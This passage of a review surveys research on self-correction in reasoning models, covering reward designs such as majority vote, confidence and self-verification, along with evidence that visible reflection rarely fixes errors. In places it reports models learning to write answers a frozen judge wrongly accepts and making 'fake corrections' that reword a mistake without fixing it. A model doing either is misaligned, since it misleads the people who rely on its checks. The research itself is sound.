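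SCFT raised the average accuracy of a 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 from 58.5% to 61.7% over four benchmarks, and RLERR raised it to 65.1%. Training on the same amount of the model's own correct solutions gave 59.1%. With a 1.5B model on AIME 2024, rewarding only reflection or only right answers left accuracy at about 42–44%, while rewarding both produced a peak near 49%. This supports the idea that rewarding reflection improves on rewarding right answers alone, though the extra signal comes from a stronger model's judgement.

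It is harder to say whether the reflections now correct more errors. Wang and colleagues measure an "effective reflection ratio", the share of all reflection words that occur in responses with a right final answer. A "wait" that changes nothing therefore counts as effective if the answer is right. If every response contained the same number of reflection words, the ratio would equal accuracy. The ratio also rises when wrong responses get shorter.

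They also tested correction directly by having models revise another model's answers to the 30 problems of AIME 2024. Seven of these answers were right at the start. Six were right after revision by the untrained 7B model, ten after SCFT, and fifteen after RLERR, which spoiled only one right answer. But the RLERR model solves 63.1% of the same problems, or about 19 of the 30, when it works alone, so it would have done better to ignore the answers it was given.

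*ReflexiCoder* (Jiang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) rewards a model for the whole sequence of writing a program, reflecting on possible bugs and repairing it. The trained model does this without running any tests. The 8B model scores 94.5% on HumanEval and 52.2% on the harder LiveCodeBench, while using about 40% less computation than the base model. According to the preprint, it reflects exactly once in virtually all cases. This limits computation, but it means the decision to reflect does not depend on whether the model has detected a bug. Evidence of detection would have to come from which programs it then changes, and the final scores do not separate repaired programs from those that were right in the first draft.

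### What checked answers limit

All of these methods use checked results during training, even when the finished model works without them. The most obvious limit is on subject matter, since an essay or a legal argument has no gold label or test suite. Wang and colleagues list the need for known answers among the limitations of SCFT. Ma and colleagues found that error detection dropped outside mathematics, which suggests that training in checkable subjects will not fully make up for the lack of checked results in others.

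Checking only the result also leaves the reflection loosely supervised. A model can receive no reward when it correctly identifies an error but fails to fix it, and full reward when it flags a correct step as wrong and then solves the problem again. Process rewards like those in S2R reduce this problem, but they still check the model's verdict on each solution against the final answer, so a solution that reaches the right number through bad reasoning counts as correct.

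The model must also succeed on some retries, because a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a problem if every retry fails. Bensal and colleagues found that their method did not work for models without some basic ability at the task; Llama-3.2-3B never learned to correct its function calls. This kind of reinforcement learning can make rare corrections common, but it cannot directly teach a correction that the model never produces.

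Liu and colleagues propose a way to address the shortage of labels. Once a model has learned to judge its own solutions, its judgments could replace the checker's on problems with no known answer. Any bias in those judgments would then carry over into the reward.

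## The view that a model can supervise itself

The RISE researchers proposed replacing the answer checker with a trained judge, but training the judge still takes gold labels. Self-supervised refinement needs none at any stage, because it rewards agreement, confidence or the model's own verdicts. If it works, models could train on any question, including those nobody has answered yet.

### Why disagreement is informative

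If a model answers the same problem twice and gets 12 and then 15, we can tell without a gold label that at least one answer is wrong. Knowing which answer to trust is harder, but there are two reasons to think a model can often do it.

Correct solutions to a mathematics problem all end at the same number, but mistakes lead to many different ones. A model that is right only 30% of the time can therefore still give the right answer more often than any other, for example if its errors are spread evenly over ten wrong answers. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports this effect for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the AIME 2024 competition. A single answer was right 12.9% of the time, but the most common answer was right for 37% of the problems.

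The other idea is that judging an answer is easier than producing one. In *Language Model Self-improvement by Reinforcement Learning Contemplation without External Supervision*, Pang, Li and colleagues (2026) had three sizes of FLAN-T5 write sentences using given words, then judge whether each sentence had succeeded. From the smallest model to the largest, 27%, 39% and 60% of the sentences were right, compared with 42%, 54% and 66% of the verdicts. However, a yes-or-no verdict is easier to get right by luck. Rejecting every sentence would have been right 73% and 61% of the time for the two smaller models, so only the largest did better than a constant answer.

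Pang and colleagues have better evidence from another test, in which the model replaced any answer it judged wrong with a new one. Average accuracy on twelve reasoning tasks rose from 34.4% to 36.1%, which suggests that its judgments carried a little information.

### Rewarding agreement

Test-time reinforcement learning, or TTRL, uses a majority-vote reward. Zuo and colleagues sample 64 answers to each problem and treat the most common one, $y^*$, as if it were the gold label. They then train on 32 of the samples with GRPO, using the reward

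$$R_i = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } y_i = y^*\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

"Test-time" means that the model trains on the questions it will be tested on, without seeing their answers.

Suppose that five of eight samples say 12 and three say 15. The vote gives the 12s a reward of 1, so the mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.48. The table compares the resulting advantages with those from gold labels:

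| Answer | Samples | Majority vote | Gold label is 12 | Gold label is 15 | Gold label is 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5 | +0.77 | +0.77 | −0.77 | 0 |
| 15 | 3 | −1.29 | −1.29 | +1.29 | 0 |

If 12 is correct, the vote gives the same training signal as the gold label. If 15 is correct, every sign is reversed, and training makes the right answer less likely. If the correct answer is 9, which the model never gave, the model would learn nothing from a gold label, but the vote still pushes it toward 12.

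Zuo and colleagues point out that a wrong vote still produces many correct rewards, since most wrong answers differ from the voted one and correctly get a zero. On AIME 2024, 92% of the initial rewards were correct, although only 37% of the voted labels were. The 92% is less reassuring than it sounds, because when only 12.9% of answers are right, giving every answer a zero would be correct about 87% of the time.

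The positive rewards matter more than the negative ones. If four of 32 samples share a wrong answer, two are right, and the other 26 are all different and wrong, rewarding the most common answer gives 26 samples the correct reward. But the four matching wrong answers get an advantage of +2.65, while all the others, including the two right answers, get −0.38.

The reported gains are nevertheless large. Training on each benchmark separately raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on 500 MATH problems. The MATH result came close to that of training on the same questions with gold labels. But accuracy fell slightly on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 29.1% to 27.7%.

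Some of the improvement probably came from finishing answers within the token limit, which was 3,072 for most of the models. On the easiest MATH problems, answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B shrank from an average of 2,339 tokens to 624, while its accuracy rose from 25.9% to 71.2%. Before training, it had done worse on these problems than on those of medium difficulty (36.3%), which suggests that something other than mathematical ability was holding it back. The result for DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B is more convincing because that model had already been trained to reason and had a limit of 32,768 tokens. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 51.7% to 69.2%.

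The vote can also label problems that the model writes itself. *SeRL* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) started with 500 MATH problems and had the model write more like them, keeping only those on which the model's answers showed moderate agreement. After one round, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct rose from 47.6% to 48.6% on MATH-500, compared with 49.7% after one round on 7,500 human-written problems with gold labels. The SeRL model reached 52.6% after two more rounds, which the gold-label model did not get.

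### Rewarding confidence

Comparing final answers requires answers short enough for a program to match. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, avoid this with Intuitor, which rewards the model's confidence in the tokens it writes. Their measure, self-certainty, is the average distance between the model's next-token probabilities and a uniform distribution $U$, which gives every token in the vocabulary $\mathcal V$ the same probability:

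$$u(o) = \frac{1}{|o|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o|} D_{KL}(U\,\|\,p_t) = -\frac{1}{|o|\,|\mathcal V|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o|}\sum_{v\in\mathcal V}\log\big(|\mathcal V|\,p_t(v)\big)$$

Here $|o|$ is the length of the output and $p_t(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ at step $t$. With a vocabulary of four tokens, equal probabilities give a self-certainty of 0. Probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 0.43, and probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 2.08. GRPO then uses $u(o)$ in place of the reward, so an answer gets a positive advantage if the model was more confident in it than in its other answers to the same problem.

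Entropy minimisation is a close relative. Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are, and EM-RL, a method that Agarwal and colleagues published in 2025, rewards a model for keeping the total low:

$$r(o) = -\sum_{t=1}^{|o|} H_t, \qquad H_t = -\sum_{v\in\mathcal V} p_t(v)\log p_t(v)$$

Entropy weights each token by its probability, so it depends mainly on the few most likely tokens. Self-certainty weights all tokens equally, so it depends more on how low the probabilities of the other tokens are. The entropy reward is also a sum over the answer, which favours short answers, while self-certainty is an average.

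Training on 7,500 MATH problems raised Qwen2.5-3B's score on MATH-500 from 54.4% to 61.2% with Intuitor and to 63.6% with either gold labels or a majority vote. The training did not include programming, but Intuitor raised the model's score on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, from 9.3% to 15.3%, while gold-label training lowered it to 8.5%. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to Intuitor's rewarding the whole solution instead of just the result.

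The most striking reported gain was Qwen2.5-1.5B's rise from 0.2% to 71.1% on GSM8K, but the model had been writing repetitive text before training, so much of the gain must have come from learning to produce a readable answer. Confidence is also only indirectly related to truth. With longer training, self-certainty can keep rising while accuracy falls, which is a form of consensus collapse.

### Rewarding the model's own verdict

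Pang and colleagues simply ask the model whether its answer is correct. In their method, reinforcement learning contemplation, the reward for an answer $o$ to a question $q$ is

$$R(q,o) = \phi\big(M^*(p_{\text{eval}}, q, o)\big)$$

where $M^*$ is a frozen copy of the original model, $p_{\text{eval}}$ is the instruction to judge the answer, and $\phi$ turns the reply into a number. For reasoning problems the number is 0 or 1. For tasks such as summarization, the model gives a score from 1 to 10. Because the judge is frozen, the model can't earn more by making the judge more lenient, though it can still learn to write answers that the judge wrongly accepts.

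Contemplation raised the average accuracy of FLAN-T5-Large, a model with 780 million parameters, from 31.2% to 37.1% on twelve reasoning tasks. With a single answer, the trained model did slightly better than a majority vote over 40 of the untrained model's answers, which scored 35.5%. Training with gold labels raised accuracy to 43.9%, so training on the model's own verdicts achieved a little under half of that gain.

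Self-checking and voting can also complement each other. Li, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap*, compared labels chosen with the help of self-checking to labels chosen by vote. Self-checking helped most when the model's answers disagreed widely, improving label accuracy by up to about five points. It made almost no difference when agreement was moderate or strong.

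Their method therefore uses the share of samples that back the most common answer to decide what to do. With moderate agreement, it accepts the vote. With strong agreement, it also accepts the vote and uses it to train the model as a verifier. With weak agreement, the model checks each leading candidate $m$ times, which gives a pass rate:

$$\text{VPR}(a_k) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbb{1}\big[\text{check } j \text{ accepts } a_k\big]$$

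The label becomes the most common answer among those that pass more than half of their checks. Suppose the five-to-three split above counts as weak agreement. If the answer 12 passes three of ten checks and 15 passes seven, the label becomes 15 and the advantages reverse. If neither answer passes more than half, the method skips the problem.

This training penalizes the verifier more for approving a wrong answer than for rejecting a right one, which should counter the drift toward approval that appeared in the small multiplication models. Verification accuracy rose during training, whereas a frozen verifier became less accurate as the solver changed. The frozen judge in Pang and colleagues' method has this drawback, although freezing it keeps the reward stable.

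### Using more than the most common answer

A majority vote chooses the label in the same way whether the answers split five to three or are unanimous. It also discards all the other answers, which on hard problems may include the right one, as *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) emphasizes. One remedy, in *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026), is to assign positive labels only when agreement is strong and to use negative labels to rule out unlikely answers.

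Yu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *RESTRAIN*, let every answer serve as a possible label. If a fraction $f_j$ of the samples give answer $j$, the training loss for that label gets the weight

$$w_j = \frac{g(f_j)}{\sum_\ell g(f_\ell)}$$

where $g$ is a function that gives more common answers more weight. In the five-to-three example, the simplest choice, $g(f)=f$, would give weights of 0.625 and 0.375. The two sets of advantages then partly cancel, leaving +0.19 for each 12 and −0.32 for each 15. The model still moves toward 12, but only a quarter as far. RESTRAIN uses a bell-shaped $g$, so its actual weights differ.

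The method has two other safeguards. If even the most common answer has too few votes, all rewards become zero and every sample gets the same penalty, which makes the model less likely to repeat any of those answers. The method also gives less weight to problems on which the original model's answers disagreed. It computes these weights once, before training, so that growing agreement during training can't inflate them.

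Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, look at the steps before the final answer. Their method, CoVo, pauses a solution after each step and measures how likely the model would be to give each of the competing answers at that point. Let $d(s_i,y)$ be the average negative log-probability of answer $y$ after step $i$, so that a smaller value means a more likely answer. For a solution with $T$ such points, numbered from 0, and final answer $y_0$,

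$$\text{Con} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=0}^{T-1}\mathbb{1}\big[d(s_i,y_0)=\min_k d(s_i,y_k)\big]$$

$$\text{Vol} = \frac{1}{T}\max\big\{i : d(s_i,y_0)\neq\min_k d(s_i,y_k)\big\}$$

Consistency is the share of points in a solution at which its final answer was already the most likely. Volatility is the position of the last point at which another answer was ahead, divided by the number of points. If a solution has ten points and another answer leads only at points 2 and 5, its consistency is 0.8 and its volatility is 0.5. Zhang, Yao and colleagues found that correct solutions tend to settle on their final answer early and keep it, so CoVo rewards high consistency and low volatility, averaged over all samples with the same final answer. It also adds a bonus for exploring less likely steps.

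This reward is poorly suited to self-correction. A solution that heads toward a wrong answer and fixes the error near the end has low consistency and high volatility, which lowers the reward for the right answer it reached.

*Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) refines the confidence reward instead. An answer can have high average confidence and still contain a few very uncertain tokens, so the paper's method, SIF, ranks the tokens in each answer by self-certainty and divides the ranking into ten windows, from the most certain tokens to the least. One answer beats another if its average self-certainty is higher in at least eight windows. An answer that beats at least three quarters of the others gets a reward of 1. Answers too short for this comparison are excluded from training.

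SIF's filtering selected only slightly better answers. Late in training, 73.3% of the answers it kept were right, compared with 71.1% of all answers. Rewarding the two answers with the highest average certainty worked well at first but failed later, so the comparison across windows seems to matter.

### How close the results come to gold labels

The main results for these methods come from different tests, so scores in the table are comparable only within a row. The vote column gives the result of majority-vote training in the same experiment, where available.

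| Method | Model | Test | Before | Vote | Method | Gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intuitor | Qwen2.5-3B | MATH-500 | 54.4% | 63.6% | 61.2% | 63.6% |
| CoVo | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | MATH-500 | 47.0% | – | 51.2% | 51.8% |
| RESTRAIN | Qwen3-4B-Base | Six benchmarks | 38.0% | 42.2% | 51.0% | 51.4% |
| Vote with self-checking | Qwen3-4B-Base | Six benchmarks | 31.3% | 32.7% | 42.5% | 45.6% |
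| SIF | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Twelve benchmarks | 24.0% | 35.6% | 39.2% | 36.1% |
| SIF | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Twelve benchmarks | 24.7% | 27.1% | 26.2% | 27.6% |

The table supports the claim that a model's own outputs can provide a useful reward, but gives less support to the stronger claim that gold labels are unnecessary. RESTRAIN trails gold-label training by only 0.4 points on average, but by about three points on the four mathematics benchmarks. It makes up most of that gap on general science questions.

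On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, SIF beats gold-label training by three points. More accurate labels can't explain this, because gold labels are already correct. Perhaps SIF reinforced a more useful style of answer, or the gold-label run was not as good as it could have been. On Llama, SIF scores below both gold labels and a simple vote.

### What the training changes

*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the field into methods that improve a model's state and methods that only use more computation on each answer. The methods above use extra computation to produce a reward, then use the reward to update the weights. Afterwards the model can answer in one attempt. Pang and colleagues present this as an advantage over Self-Refine and similar methods, since the trained model doesn't have to write and revise several drafts.

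The most direct effect of a majority-vote reward is that later answers agree more. This can make a model more accurate on its first attempt while reducing the range of problems it can solve. When Li, Shan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with TTRL, the accuracy of a single answer rose from 31.3% to 32.7%, but the share of problems with at least one right answer in 16 attempts fell from 63.3% to 51.3%. With their own method, which preserves variety by adding a reward for correct-looking solutions of unusual length, that share rose to 70.0%.

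None of these rewards compares an earlier answer with a revised one. The majority-vote reward is the same whether a model gets the answer right immediately or makes a mistake and fixes it. The confidence reward can favour checking that achieves nothing. Lu and colleagues describe a model trained with Intuitor that was listing the divisors of 284. It went over its list repeatedly but left out 142, although it had computed 284/2 = 142 earlier in the same solution. Its average self-certainty was higher than earlier in training, when the model was more accurate.

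Training without labels can be designed to include revision. In *Beyond Self-Consistency*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) have a model solve a problem, then solve it again with its previous solution provided. A frozen copy of the original model is given the newer solution and predicts each next token of a fresh attempt, and the model in training learns to match those predictions. The model in training practises both answering from scratch and revising an earlier solution.

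This raised Qwen3-4B's first-attempt accuracy from 55.8% to 61.9% across five mathematics competitions, compared with 58.0% for TTRL. Wu and colleagues also looked at six problems where the original model's most common answer was wrong. Their method corrected the most common answer on two of them, while TTRL corrected none.

It is less clear that the model became better at revising. Ten rounds of revision added 8.6 points to the untrained 4B model's accuracy and 7.7 points to the trained one's. Training did increase the gain from revision for the other two models, from 4.9 to 8.5 points for the 1.7B model and from 6.2 to 8.1 for the 8B model. The model is also instructed to solve the problem independently, so it can improve its answer without finding the error in its previous solution. When the untrained 4B model was explicitly instructed to check and correct its previous solution, it repaired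 2.1% of wrong answers per round, compared with 3.8% under the original instruction.

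## The view that visible reflection is mostly surface

Some researchers think reasoning models correct errors in their own traces about as rarely as Wu and colleagues' untrained model did when told to check its work. They think the frequent use of phrases like "wait" and "let me double-check" in these traces is mostly a stylistic habit.

### What follows the first answer

*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed count. They collected traces from eight reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Qwen3-8B. Each model wrote 3,427 solutions to problems from five mathematics benchmarks. A separate language model read each trace and recorded every line that gave an answer to the problem, without judging whether the answer was right. Human annotators checked 426 of these candidate answers and accepted 94%.

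Kang and colleagues count the text between one candidate answer and the next as one reflection. Over 90% of reflections were confirmatory, and for most models fewer than 2% were corrective. The text after the first candidate took up 17% to 48% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points.

Six of the eight models also seemed to reflect more on easier problems, where they needed it less, because they repeated their answers more often. Qwen3-8B gave an average of 6.9 candidate answers per problem on MATH-500, but only 4.3 on the much harder AIME 2024. The pattern reverses when reflection is measured in tokens, since all eight models wrote more text after the first answer on AIME 2024 than on MATH-500.

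The 90% figure is weaker evidence that reflection is superficial than it looks. If a model's first answer is right 90% of the time, even a perfect check can only confirm it in those cases. The extractor also records every line that restates the answer, including the closing "therefore", which further lowers the share of corrections. On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B got 7.8% of its first answers wrong and gave almost six more candidate answers per problem. Per 100 problems, that is about 8 wrong first answers and 594 reflections. If the model had fixed all of those errors, only 1.3% of its reflections would have been corrective.

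Comparing the first answer with the final one avoids this problem. The table uses accuracies from Kang and colleagues, and "errors removed" is the net fall in wrong answers as a share of the wrong first answers:

| Model | AIME 2024, first and final | Errors removed | MATH-500, first and final | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 89.6%, 90.0% | 4% | 95.2%, 98.4% | 67% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.7%, 82.1% | 2% | 92.2%, 97.4% | 67% |
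| Magistral-Small | 83.8%, 84.2% | 2% | 94.0%, 97.0% | 50% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 76.4%, 78.5% | 9% | 90.9%, 93.9% | 33% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 53.3%, 52.1% | −3% | 85.2%, 90.8% | 38% |

Reflection had almost no effect on AIME 2024, but on MATH-500 it removed between a third and two thirds of the errors. Some of these corrections may not be real, because when the extractor mistakes an intermediate number for an answer, the model appears to correct an error it never made. A 6% extraction error rate is large compared with a gain of three to five points.

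A more basic limitation is that this method covers only what comes after a complete answer. If a model makes a sign error halfway through a derivation, writes "wait" and fixes the error before reaching an answer, that answer counts as right on the first try. More than half of the tokens come before the first candidate answer, so the "first try" could contain a good deal of self-correction.

### What models learn from reflective text

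Models trained on long traces full of reflection do become more accurate, which is puzzling if the reflections change so little. To find out why, Kang and colleagues took traces in which the right answer appeared more than six times. They cut copies of each trace at the first through sixth candidate answers and had the original model write a final answer from each cut. This gave six training sets of 28 million tokens each. Because shorter traces use fewer tokens, the set with the least reflection covered 6,754 problems, while the set with the most covered 3,405.

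They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each set. With traces from Qwen3-8B, accuracy was 4.05 points higher after training on the most reflective set than on the least reflective one. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points and later changes for only 0.3, although the models wrote 5,636 more tokens of reflection per solution. With traces from DeepSeek-R1, later changes accounted for 1.15 of 3.8 points. Kang and colleagues suggest that training on repeated checking exposes the model to several routes to the same answer, which helps it find a good route on new problems.

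Most reflections in these traces repeat a right answer, so a model could hardly have learned from them how to correct a wrong one. Kang and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment on 6,000 problems for which Qwen3-8B had written both a trace with a correction and a trace with only confirmations. They varied the share of corrective traces from none to all. In every mix, the chance that a right candidate followed a wrong one stayed at 5% to 6% for the Llama model and about 4% to 5% for the Qwen model. This agrees with the STaR and Pair-SFT results, in which fine-tuning on examples of correction did little to improve a model's ability to correct itself.

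Reinforcement learning on final answers showed a similar pattern. In the 7B version of MiroMind-M1, it raised the accuracy of first answers by 7.7 points and the gain from later reflection by 0.1. In the 32B version, the increases were 4.6 and 0.3. Ordinary reinforcement learning thus seems to do little to help models repair finished answers, though corrections made before the first answer may partly explain why first answers improved.

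### Changes of approach within a solution

D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for changes anywhere in the trace. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO and tested checkpoints, which are copies of the models saved every 50 training steps. All three models worked on MATH-500 problems. The smallest also worked on cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour puzzles, in which the player slides vehicles on a crowded grid to free one car. The tests produced more than a million traces.

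A trace counts as containing a shift if it has a cue such as "wait" or "actually" and GPT-4o judges that the model then materially revised its plan. Human annotators checked these labels using guidelines that exclude small arithmetic fixes, the kind of repair SCoRe made best.

An "aha" moment has to meet a stricter definition. For a given problem, let $P_i$ be a probability estimated from the traces of checkpoint $i$. Checkpoint $k$ has an "aha" moment on that problem if

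$$P_i(\text{correct})<\delta_1 \quad\text{and}\quad P_i(\text{shift})<\delta_2 \quad\text{for every earlier checkpoint } i<k,$$

$$P_k(\text{correct}\mid\text{shift})-P_k(\text{correct})>\delta_3$$

The earlier checkpoints must nearly always fail and rarely shift, and traces with a shift at checkpoint $k$ must be more accurate than the average trace there. These criteria describe insight that appears suddenly during training, so they exclude a model that could already correct itself before training. The estimates are also rough, because they rest on only eight attempts per problem at each checkpoint and sampling temperature. In several published examples, only one of the eight attempts was right, and it happened to be the one with a shift. Even so, the detector flagged just 1.79% of samples.

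Ordinary shifts were also rare, appearing in 6.31% of traces, and accuracy was usually lower in traces with a shift than in those without one. On mathematics, the 1.5B model was right in 14.4% of traces with a shift and 32.7% of those without. The figures were 28.2% and 66.1% for the 7B model, and 28.2% and 45.7% for Llama. Crosswords were an exception, with 20.1% accuracy with a shift and 9.6% without one.

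D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also pool the 1.5B model's results across all three tasks, which gives 2.6% accuracy with a shift and 16.4% without. This comparison is misleading because more than 80% of the pooled shifts come from Rush Hour, where the model solved almost nothing whether it shifted or not. Much of the gap therefore comes from differences between the tasks.

### Whether shifts cause errors or follow them

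A hard problem could make a model both change its approach and get the answer wrong, so d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro used a regression that compares traces of the same problem and holds temperature fixed. The mathematics gap shrank from 18.4 to 8.3 points for the 1.5B model, from 37.9 to 8.3 for the 7B model and from 17.6 to 5.3 for Llama. More than half of each gap came from differences between problems or temperatures. The crossword advantage shrank from 10.5 to 3.3 points, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

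The control can't remove differences between attempts at the same problem. Suppose a model tries one problem ten times. Five attempts go smoothly and reach the right answer. The other five contain an early mistake. In three of these, the model changes its approach in response to the mistake, and one of the three reaches the right answer. The remaining two continue without a change and fail. Accuracy is 33% for attempts with a shift and 71% for those without, even though the only attempt to recover from a mistake did so after a shift. To measure the effect of shifts, researchers would have to take attempts that have just gone wrong and continue each one both with and without a change of approach.

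D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro conclude that shifts are symptoms of unstable reasoning. This fits their data, but a shift could still sometimes correct the instability that produced it. Their traces also can't show whether the model's hidden states change before it writes "wait".

The models are poor stand-ins for strong reasoning models. Training raised the 1.5B model's mathematics accuracy only from 31% to 35%, and the 7B model's from 61.6% to 66.4%. The mathematics prompt also set a 750-token limit, so a model that abandoned one approach late might not have had room to finish another.

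The DeepSeek-R1 figures, meant to show that the pattern holds for stronger models, are unreliable. D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro report that the model solved about 54% of MATH-500 problems in traces without a shift and 20% in traces with one. In *FoE*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) measured its accuracy on the same benchmark at 97.2%, with solutions averaging 4,716 tokens. If the 750-token limit also applied to DeepSeek-R1, it would have cut off most solutions of that length. The shift rate also differs between D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's main text (0.00% to 0.25%) and their tables (about 5%).

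### The forced second pass

Spontaneous shifts rarely seemed to help, but prompted ones sometimes did. D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro ran each problem a second time with the added sentence "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." The 1.5B model's mathematics accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. On the second pass, the model corrected 23% of its wrong answers and changed 23% of its right answers to wrong ones. Accuracy still rose because the model had started with about twice as many wrong answers as right ones.

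They compared the second pass only with the first, not with another attempt under the original prompt. Such an attempt would have the same expected accuracy as the first, so about as many answers would improve as get worse. In fact 50,574 answers improved and 23,500 got worse, so luck in sampling doesn't explain the gain. The added sentence might, because "Let's think this through step by step" is a familiar way to improve a model's first answer. Huang and colleagues had already shown how the effect of a better instruction can be mistaken for self-correction. A fair test would put that sentence in the first prompt too, and compare the two passes with a majority vote that uses the same amount of computation.

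The effect did not hold for every model. Qwen2.5-7B gained 6.0 points in a smaller test, but Llama-3.1-8B lost 4.2. The 1.5B model gained 15.4 points on the fifth of answers where its next-token probabilities were most spread out, compared with 5.8 on the rest. D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro recommend using this uncertainty to decide when to trigger a second pass. But the uncertain answers were also wrong more often at first, so there were more errors to correct. In a regression that accounted for the problem and for whether the first answer was right, uncertainty no longer clearly predicted success on the second pass.

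### Why later solutions can be worse

Reasoning models often solve a problem, then try it again by another method within the same trace. Jiang and colleagues argue that the first solution is usually the best. In their account, errors grow like trees because a wrong value in one step leads to wrong values in later ones. Several independent mistakes produce a "forest of errors", which gives the paper its title.

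A language model builds the forest by finding the errors in a trace and scoring how directly each earlier error led to each later one. For Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025, the first solution averaged 6.9 trees with 7.1 errors each, while later solutions averaged 8.1 trees with 8.4 errors each. When Jiang and colleagues corrected an error but left its source in place, the source produced a new error within 15 steps in 84% of cases. Correcting the root of a tree cut the errors in that tree by 58%. These results make sense because a mistake stays in the text that every later step builds on.

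They also inserted prompts telling the model that it had made an error early in the trace. During the first solution, the model genuinely corrected the error 67% of the time. During later solutions, 64% of its responses were "fake corrections", in which it changed the wording but kept reasoning from the mistake, and another 31% did not correct the error at all. The fake corrections are some of the most direct evidence for the surface view.

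The error counts should be read with caution. On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B's first solutions contained an average of 3.9 trees with 5.6 errors each, or roughly 22 errors per solution, yet the model got 96% of the problems right. If the averages cover all solutions, most of these errors must have been harmless or corrected later.

The claim that later solutions do harm is also weaker than it first appears. Jiang and colleagues report how often a later solution turned a right answer wrong, but their percentages leave out every case in which both solutions were right. For Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025, 15.5% of the remaining cases went from right to wrong and 5.4% from wrong to right. If the model had always submitted its later answer, dropping the later solutions would have raised its accuracy by about four points, but when Jiang and colleagues dropped them, accuracy rose only from 61.1% to 61.3%.

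Dropping the later solutions never changed accuracy by more than 0.2 points across seven models and five benchmarks. DeepSeek-R1 stayed at 97.2% on MATH-500 while its average solution shrank from 4,716 tokens to 2,769. So the later solutions seem to have mostly wasted tokens without hurting accuracy.

### Repeating the same kind of mistake

Mathematics problems have one right answer, so results on them may overstate how well reflection works on open-ended tasks. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, to write new questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test. Each question needed a tempting wrong answer and a single right one, and could not copy an existing test question. Three language models judged the questions, and a question failed if any of them rejected it on a required criterion.

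Only 59 of 256 questions (23.0%) passed at first. The models then learned which ones had failed, wrote advice to themselves and tried again. The pass rate rose to 44.1%, but it could not have fallen, because the models kept every question that had passed and replaced only the failures. The researchers categorised 120 of the first-round failures, and in 97 of them (80.8%) the model made the same kind of mistake again. Some of these repeats could be chance, since two unrelated failures will often match if one kind of mistake is very common.

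A more useful comparison is with models that tried again without first writing themselves advice. Among failed second attempts, 88.8% repeated the original kind of mistake after retrying without advice, compared with 84% to 85% after the models had written themselves keywords, instructions or an explanation. Writing about the mistake made it only slightly less likely to recur. This setting should have favoured reflection, because the models did not have to detect the failures themselves.

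### When a check is worth its cost

A check can be worthwhile even if it changes nothing. Someone who adds up a long bill twice will usually get the same total, but they can't know in advance which bills contain a mistake. The value of checking depends on how many errors it catches overall and how much effort it takes.

Kang and colleagues measured this by stopping Qwen3-8B as soon as a small detector found the model's first candidate answer. This reduced token use by 30% and lowered average accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%, so the model made about a quarter more errors. Without early stopping, the model generated about 119,000 extra tokens for each additional right answer, nearly as many as in eight complete solutions. That could be worthwhile for a calculation that people will rely on, but not for a routine exercise. Using the same tokens for fresh attempts might also work better, but Kang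 and colleagues do not compare the two.

The experiment may overstate the value of checking. On AIME 2024, stopping early lowered accuracy by 4.2 points, although the model's first and final answers differed by only 0.4 points. The detector may sometimes have stopped the model before it had properly answered. Kang and colleagues also trained a second small model to predict from the problem alone whether reflection was likely to help. If it was, they let the main model continue to a third candidate answer. This reduced the loss to 2.9 points while still using 24.5% fewer tokens.

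Jiang and colleagues could shorten traces without losing accuracy because they waited for the model's answer to settle rather than stopping at its first answer. They interrupted the model every two steps and asked for its answer with four differently worded prompts, taking twelve samples for each. They stopped the model only when the most common answer was the same for all four prompts and made up at least 60% of the samples for each. The model could therefore keep checking while its answer was still changing, and lost only the text it would have written after the answer settled.

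Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, found that a model's word probabilities help to identify this surplus text. They use the term "self-affirmation reflection" for a passage that merely endorses what came before, often after a correct step. Models tend to give the opening of such a passage a lower probability than the opening of other reflections. When the researchers sampled again from the same point, the model often skipped the reflection and went straight to its conclusion. So they blocked "wait" only when the model gave it a low probability. This shortened solutions by 8% to 19% across five models, with almost no change in accuracy.

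## Whether reinforcement learning creates reflection or inherits it

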